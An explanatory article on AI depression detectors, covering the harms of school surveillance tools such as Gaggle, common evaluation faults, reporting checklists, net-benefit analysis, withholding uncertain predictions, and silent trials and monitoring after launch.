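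No one knows whether this monitoring prevents suicides. Lawrence officials say that Gaggle has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. The Independent's *Takeaways from our investigation on AI-powered school surveillance*, a summary of an AP and *Seattle Times* investigation, reports that no independent study has shown a measurable fall in student suicides or violence. A 2023 report by the research organisation RAND found only "scant evidence" of either benefits or risks. Benjamin Boudreaux, who co-wrote the report, said that more alerts will not improve suicide prevention in a school without enough counsellors.

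### Correct flags without consent

Correct detections can also cause harm. When reporters asked the Vancouver district for records of its Gaggle alerts, officials accidentally gave them access to almost 3,500 unredacted student documents. Gaggle had stored screenshots of the writing behind each alert, some of it about suicide attempts, at links that needed no password. The exposure would have been just as bad if every alert had been correct, and arguably worse, because the correct alerts contained the most sensitive material. Gaggle's links now require a login after the first 72 hours. They work without one until then so that schools' emergency contacts can open an alert quickly at night.

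The same records may have revealed to school officials that at least six students were gay, transgender or struggling with their gender identity. In Durham, North Carolina, an advocate reported that an alert about self-harm had led to a student being outed to their family. The alert may have identified a real risk of self-harm while also putting the student at risk at home. The Durham school board stopped using Gaggle because it thought the possible benefit did not justify the damage to students' trust in adults.

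Loss of trust can also make detection worse. A News From The States column raises the concern that monitored students will learn to keep their feelings to themselves instead of confiding in a teacher, and that teachers will avoid assignments about topics like depression and suicide. This is a plausible argument, not a measured effect, and the effect would be hard to see in a detector's results. If distressed students stop writing about their feelings on school accounts, the number of alerts falls, and the school may conclude that its students are doing better.

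Detectors can use what other people write, which makes asking for consent harder. Ricard and colleagues recruited 749 Instagram users who agreed to share their profiles. A model that used comments, mostly from followers, on these users' posts had an AUC of 0.71 for depression, compared with 0.63 for a model that used the posts themselves. The test set had only 78 people, eight of them depressed, so the difference may be due to chance. Even so, someone who never writes about their mood could get a high score because of how their friends reply to them.

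Nine current and former Lawrence students took the question of consent to court in August 2025, when they sued the school district. According to Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district sued in federal court*, they allege that the district searches all students' expression without any suspicion of wrongdoing, which they say violates their constitutional rights to free speech and to freedom from unreasonable searches. They also allege that the district never honoured a promise to exempt student journalists. During the case, the district replaced Gaggle with a similar product, ManagedMethods. The district argues that it needs such software to comply with laws on children's online safety, as Lawrence Journal-World's *Federal judge orders Lawrence school district to pay attorney fees to students* (2026) reports.

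So far the court has ruled only on a side issue, finding that the district broke the state's open-records law by delaying its answers to student journalists who asked about the change of software. Schneider (2026), in *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit*, reports that the district must pay more than $113,000 of the students' legal fees. The privacy and free-speech claims remain allegations, and a jury is due to hear them in January 2027.

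## How to check and correct a detector before relying on it

Developers and buyers can find many of a detector's faults before anyone acts on its flags, but no single check finds them all. The table lists the faults described so far, a check for each, and what that check requires or misses.

| Fault | Check that exposes it | Cost or blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| High accuracy from rarely flagging anyone | Compare with never flagging and always flagging; recalculate precision for the expected prevalence | Almost free, but the prevalence may be a guess |
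| Labels that do not stand for depression | Give a subsample clinical interviews | Expensive, and clinicians disagree too |
| The same people or copied posts in training and test data | Split by person and by original post, then retrain | Impossible if the dataset has no user IDs |
| A lucky result on a small test set | Report margins of error, repeat the training, test on each person in turn | More computing, and no substitute for more people |
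| Shortcuts | Train on the suspected cue alone, or mask it | Finds only the cues that someone suspects |
| Misread negation, past distress or other people's symptoms | Test pairs of texts that differ in one respect, with a neutral sentence as a control | A detector that ignores every edit passes many such tests |
| Scores that are too high or too low | Plot calibration for labelled people from the place of use | Needs new labels |
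| Different answers from equally accurate versions | Run several versions on the same people and count disagreements | Misses errors that all versions share |
| Failure on new sources, later dates or particular groups | Run external tests and report each group separately | Small groups give wide margins of error |

Some of these checks correct the reported figure but do not change the detector. The repairs described earlier also have limits. A new cut-off fitted to 40 labelled people does not change how a detector ranks people, and temperature scaling cannot correct the scores when every score is too low. Retraining on test sentences may only make a detector flag more texts.

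### What a paper should report

TRIPOD (Transparent Reporting of a multivariable prediction model for Individual Prognosis Or Diagnosis) is a checklist of details readers need to judge a model, including who took part, how the researchers defined the outcome and how they validated the model. The current version, TRIPOD+AI, has 27 items.

Zhang and colleagues scored the 15 text-based depression models in their review against an adapted reporting checklist. On average, the papers reported 13.9 items, with a range of 9 to 19. The review gives the checklist's length as 21 items in one place and 27 in another, so the average paper reported either about two thirds or about half of what it should have.

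Models with better reporting also performed better, and scores on the TRIPOD reporting checklist accounted for 71% of the variation in performance between studies. Better reporting is unlikely to be the whole cause. All seven models with questionnaire labels scored between 11 and 14, while seven of the eight with clinicians' diagnoses scored 15 or more, so the analysis can't separate the effect of reporting from the effect of label type.

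Following TRIPOD takes little more than the time to write things down. But TRIPOD sets no standard for performance, so a complete report can still describe a useless detector. *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (2026) offers an updated scoring system, which should make it easier to compare reporting across fields.

### Net benefit

None of the usual metrics settles whether acting on a detector's flags does more good than harm. Net benefit addresses this by subtracting the false flags from the correct ones, after giving each false flag a weight. The weight depends on the threshold probability, p_t, which is the chance of depression at which acting is just worthwhile. If a clinic would interview up to ten people to find one who is depressed, its p_t is 0.1. It accepts nine unnecessary interviews for each depressed person found, so it treats a missed case as nine times as bad as an unnecessary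 interview. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the formula for n people:

$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{\text{correct flags}}{n} - \frac{\text{false flags}}{n} \times \frac{p_t}{1-p_t}$$

In the example of 10,000 adults, the detector made 513 correct flags and 943 false ones. At a p_t of 0.1, its net benefit is 0.0513 − 0.0943 / 9, or 0.041. That is as good as finding 408 of the 570 depressed people without a single false flag. The next table compares it with the second detector from that example, which had the same F1 but a sensitivity of only 50%:

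| p_t | First detector | Second detector | Flag everyone | Flag no one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.041 | 0.025 | −0.048 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.011 | 0.017 | −0.347 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.043 | 0.001 | −0.886 | 0 |

The first detector is better if the lowest chance of depression that justifies acting (p_t) is below about 25%, and the second is better if p_t is higher. At a p_t of 50%, using the first detector is worse than flagging no one.

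With its cut-off fixed, the first detector does better than flagging everyone or flagging no one whenever p_t lies between 0.7%, the share of unflagged people who are depressed, and 35%, the detector's precision. The p_t for a message with a helpline number may be below 0.7%, in which case the service should show the message to everyone. A police visit would need a p_t far above 35%, so this detector should never trigger one by itself.

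Poor calibration can make a detector worse than having none, even if its AUC is high. In the earlier example of 1,000 posts, a clinic with a p_t of 0.1 that trusted the uncorrected scores would follow up only the 200 high-scoring posts. Its net benefit would be 0.178, compared with 0.222 if it followed up all 1,000 without a detector.

Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, assessed 32 performance measures against two criteria. The correct probabilities should give the measure its best expected value, and the measure should either leave out the consequences of errors entirely or account for them properly. Only F1 failed both. When they recalibrated a model for ovarian cancer, its predicted risks moved closer to the observed ones, but its accuracy and F1 fell. A developer who judged the recalibration by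 F1 would have rejected it. Van Calster and colleagues recommend that papers report the AUC, a calibration plot, net benefit and a plot of the scores in each group.

Net benefit can be calculated using only counts that every test already produces. Choosing p_t is difficult, because doctors and patients weigh missed cases and unnecessary treatment differently. In *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) therefore recommend plotting net benefit over the whole range of reasonable values. The basic formula leaves out the time and trouble of running the model. It also assumes that the labels are correct and that the test group has the same prevalence of depression as the people who will later use the detector.

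### Withholding uncertain answers

A developer can let the detector answer only when it is confident and pass the other cases to a person. *DepressLLM* does this with the probabilities that a fine-tuned language model gives to the possible PHQ-9 totals. The researchers collected transcripts of psychiatric patients and healthy volunteers in Korea describing one happy and one painful memory, and held back those of 740 people for testing. They add up the probabilities of all totals at or above the cut-off to get P, the chance that the person is depressed, and define

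$$\text{confidence} = 2\,\left|P - 0.5\right|$$

A confidence above 0.95 therefore means that P is above 0.975 or below 0.025.

The AUC was 0.789 for all 740 people and 0.904 for those where the classifier's confidence was above 0.95. However, only 11.5% of people, about 85, met that limit, so the other 655 or so would need some other assessment. Lowering the limit to 0.5 kept 67.7% of people, with an accuracy of 80.0%. This analysis counted anyone with a PHQ-9 total of 5 or more as depressed. In the full dataset, 60% of people with totals of 5 or more were below the usual cut-off of 10.

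Two psychiatrists reviewed 16 confident errors by a version of the model that also wrote explanations. In 12 cases both agreed with the model rather than the PHQ-9 questionnaire, and in the other four they disagreed with each other. They suggested that some people had misreported their mood on the questionnaire, for example because they were barely aware of it.

This supports the model less than it seems to, because both psychiatrists were co-authors, and they commented on the model's reasoning, so they knew its answers. They also reviewed only the errors, and might have disagreed with some of the confident answers that matched the questionnaire too. In at least four cases they accepted the model's answer but said its confidence should have been lower, usually because the person had said little about their current mood. One person had talked about a son who had died, and the psychiatrists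 thought the model had given too much weight to words of grief that anyone would use. Withholding uncertain answers works only if the detector gives such cases low confidence.

Asking the model to state its confidence did not work, because its results got worse as its stated confidence rose. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) cites research in which medical language models often answered even when they could abstain. It also distinguishes asking the patient for more information from handing the case to a clinician, which a single "unsure" label combines. A detector that reads old posts can only hand the case over, but a chatbot could ask how the person has been sleeping.

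Withholding predictions also shifts work to whoever assesses the remaining people. As Lin notes, selective prediction can fail particular groups, and a referral policy needs figures for the burden of reviews and the harm from missed cases.

### Predictions based only on symptoms

Developers can also prevent shortcuts by limiting the information a detector can use. In *Improving the Generalizability of Depression Detection by Leveraging Clinical Questionnaires*, Nguyen, Yates and colleagues (2022) first trained nine small classifiers, one for each PHQ-9 symptom. They collected training posts by searching for phrases such as "can't sleep", and removed many in which the phrase was negated, hypothetical or about someone else. They then froze these classifiers and trained a second model that received only their output for each post. The second model could learn which symptoms matter, but had no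 direct access to information about a writer's hobbies or favourite forums.

They compared several versions with plain BERT on three Reddit datasets. Two of these identified depressed users by declared diagnoses and the third by posts in a depression forum. Averaging the published F1 scores gives these results:

| Model | Same dataset as training (3 tests) | Other datasets (6 tests) |
|---|---|---|
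| Counting set phrases | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Nine symptom scores | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| Nine symptoms, with more detail on each | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Nine symptom scores and one unrestricted feature | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| Plain BERT | 0.69 | 0.36 |

BERT tied for first when tested on the dataset it was trained on, but came last on other datasets, behind a program that only counts phrases. The more detailed symptom model significantly outperformed BERT in five of the six cross-dataset tests and tied with it in the sixth. Adding a single unrestricted feature raised the score on the training dataset and lowered it on other datasets, as one would expect if the feature had learned shortcuts.

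The symptom model's largest gains over BERT came when the training data were from the depression forum, with controls from a general question forum. On one of the other datasets, BERT's F1 fell from 0.82 to 0.15, while the more detailed symptom model scored 0.31. But BERT still ranked people almost as well there, with an AUC of 0.84 against the symptom model's 0.86, so a new cut-off might have recovered much of the lost F1. On the remaining dataset, BERT's AUC was only 0.66, against 0.73 for the symptom model, and changing the cut-off cannot raise AUC.

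This method lowers the benchmark score, and someone has to write the phrases. The symptom classifiers also make mistakes. On posts labelled by hand, their F1 ranged from 0.54 for loss of interest to 0.87 for eating, and they could count "I completely lost my interest in him" as a symptom. A detector that relies on symptoms will miss people who do not write about them. All three datasets came from Reddit and none had clinical labels, so Nguyen and colleagues showed that the method transfers better between similar datasets, but not that the model recognises depression in patients.

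### Phone calls and doctors' visits

Tests on ordinary health-care conversations come closer to real use. Karlin, Henry and colleagues used calls between case managers and members of a large American health plan (*Digital Phenotyping for Detecting Depression Severity in a Large Payor-Provider System*, 2025). Their model analyses the sound of the voice as well as the words, so the results do not show how well text alone would work. Case managers read out the PHQ-9 during each call, and annotators removed that part. The developers refined the model on 1,336 calls, then predicted the PHQ-9 totals for another 671 before seeing the answers.

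For a PHQ-8 total of 10 or more, the AUC on those 671 calls was 0.81, and sensitivity and specificity were both 0.72. About 56% of the callers scored 10 or more, so roughly 77% of flags would be correct. In the general population, with the same sensitivity and specificity, only 13% would be. The researchers used the cut-off at which sensitivity and specificity were equal, which they could find only once they had the callers' PHQ-8 scores. In real use, someone has to set the cut-off beforehand.

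The subgroup results need checking. The paper reports the same AUC (0.81), sensitivity (0.72) and specificity (0.72) for all 11 subgroups by age, sex, type of call and social vulnerability, including one with 51 people. Separate calculations would rarely agree that closely, so these are probably the overall figures repeated. The agreement between predicted and actual totals did differ, at 0.61 for the least socially vulnerable group and 0.44 for the most vulnerable.

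The model also underrated people with severe depression, and errors in separating the speakers interfered with removing the questionnaire, so some answers may have stayed in. Some of the authors work for Ellipsis Health, the company that ran the model. However, therapists who did not know either score listened to 42 calls where the model and the questionnaire differed widely, and they agreed with the model twice as often as with the questionnaire. This blinding makes the evidence better than the *DepressLLM* review, though these therapists too heard the same conversation as the model.

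*Depression Detection at the Point of Care* (Chen, Bedmutha and colleagues, 2026) tested four text-only models on 1,108 visits to family doctors, recorded from 2002 to 2006. Of the patients, 253 were depressed according to the PHQ-9. The best model was a prompted language model, with an AUC of 0.774, a precision of 0.40 and a sensitivity of 0.74. Using only the words of doctors and other staff gave an AUC of 0.743, slightly above the 0.736 from using only the patients' words, so the problem with Ellie's questions may also arise in ordinary clinics.

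These figures imply 187 correct flags, 283 false ones and 66 missed cases. About 10% of the unflagged patients were depressed. At a p_t of 0.1, the model's net benefit is 0.140, compared with 0.143 for interviewing every patient. At a p_t of 0.2, the model is clearly better, with a net benefit of 0.105 compared with 0.035 for interviewing everyone. Chen and colleagues chose the cut-off that gave the highest F1, but a clinic with a p_t of 0.1 would need a lower one.

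### Silent trials and monitoring after launch

Both studies used old recordings. A silent trial instead runs the detector on current patients where it will be used, without showing staff its output. Researchers then compare the scores with the patients' later assessments. The trial can reveal failed transcripts, a different prevalence of depression or a badly placed cut-off before any of these affects care. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* finds that this stage has received less attention than building models or formally evaluating them in clinics. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* reports that there is no standard way to run a silent trial.

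Labeling takes the most work because researchers have to assess unflagged people as well as flagged ones. At a prevalence of 5.7%, researchers need about 1,750 participants to include 100 depressed people, and a sensitivity estimate of 90% would still have a margin of error of six percentage points. There is also an ethical problem, because the detector may flag someone in danger when nobody is monitoring its output.

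A silent trial cannot show whether flags help patients, because nobody acts on them. Measuring that benefit requires a trial in which only some clinicians see the flags. *AI as an intervention* notes that randomised trials are expensive, and they are rare for medical AI. HealthDay's *Huge Gap Exists Between Regulatory Authorization Clinical Validation of AI Medical Devices* (2026) reports that researchers found evaluations of clinical effectiveness for only three of the 1,357 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised.

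After launch, the operator can easily track how many people the detector flags each week and how the scores are distributed. A sudden rise could come from an increase in depression or from a new use of a word. If clinicians already interview the people flagged, checking precision takes little extra work, but the interviews have to happen soon, because someone who recovers before the interview will look like a false flag.

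Missed cases are much harder to monitor. Suppose a detector screens 10,000 adults and its sensitivity falls from 90% to 70%. If the clinic interviewed 200 unflagged people at random, it would expect to find about one depressed person before the fall and four after it. Chance can hide that difference, so the clinic would often not notice that the detector was missing three times as many people.
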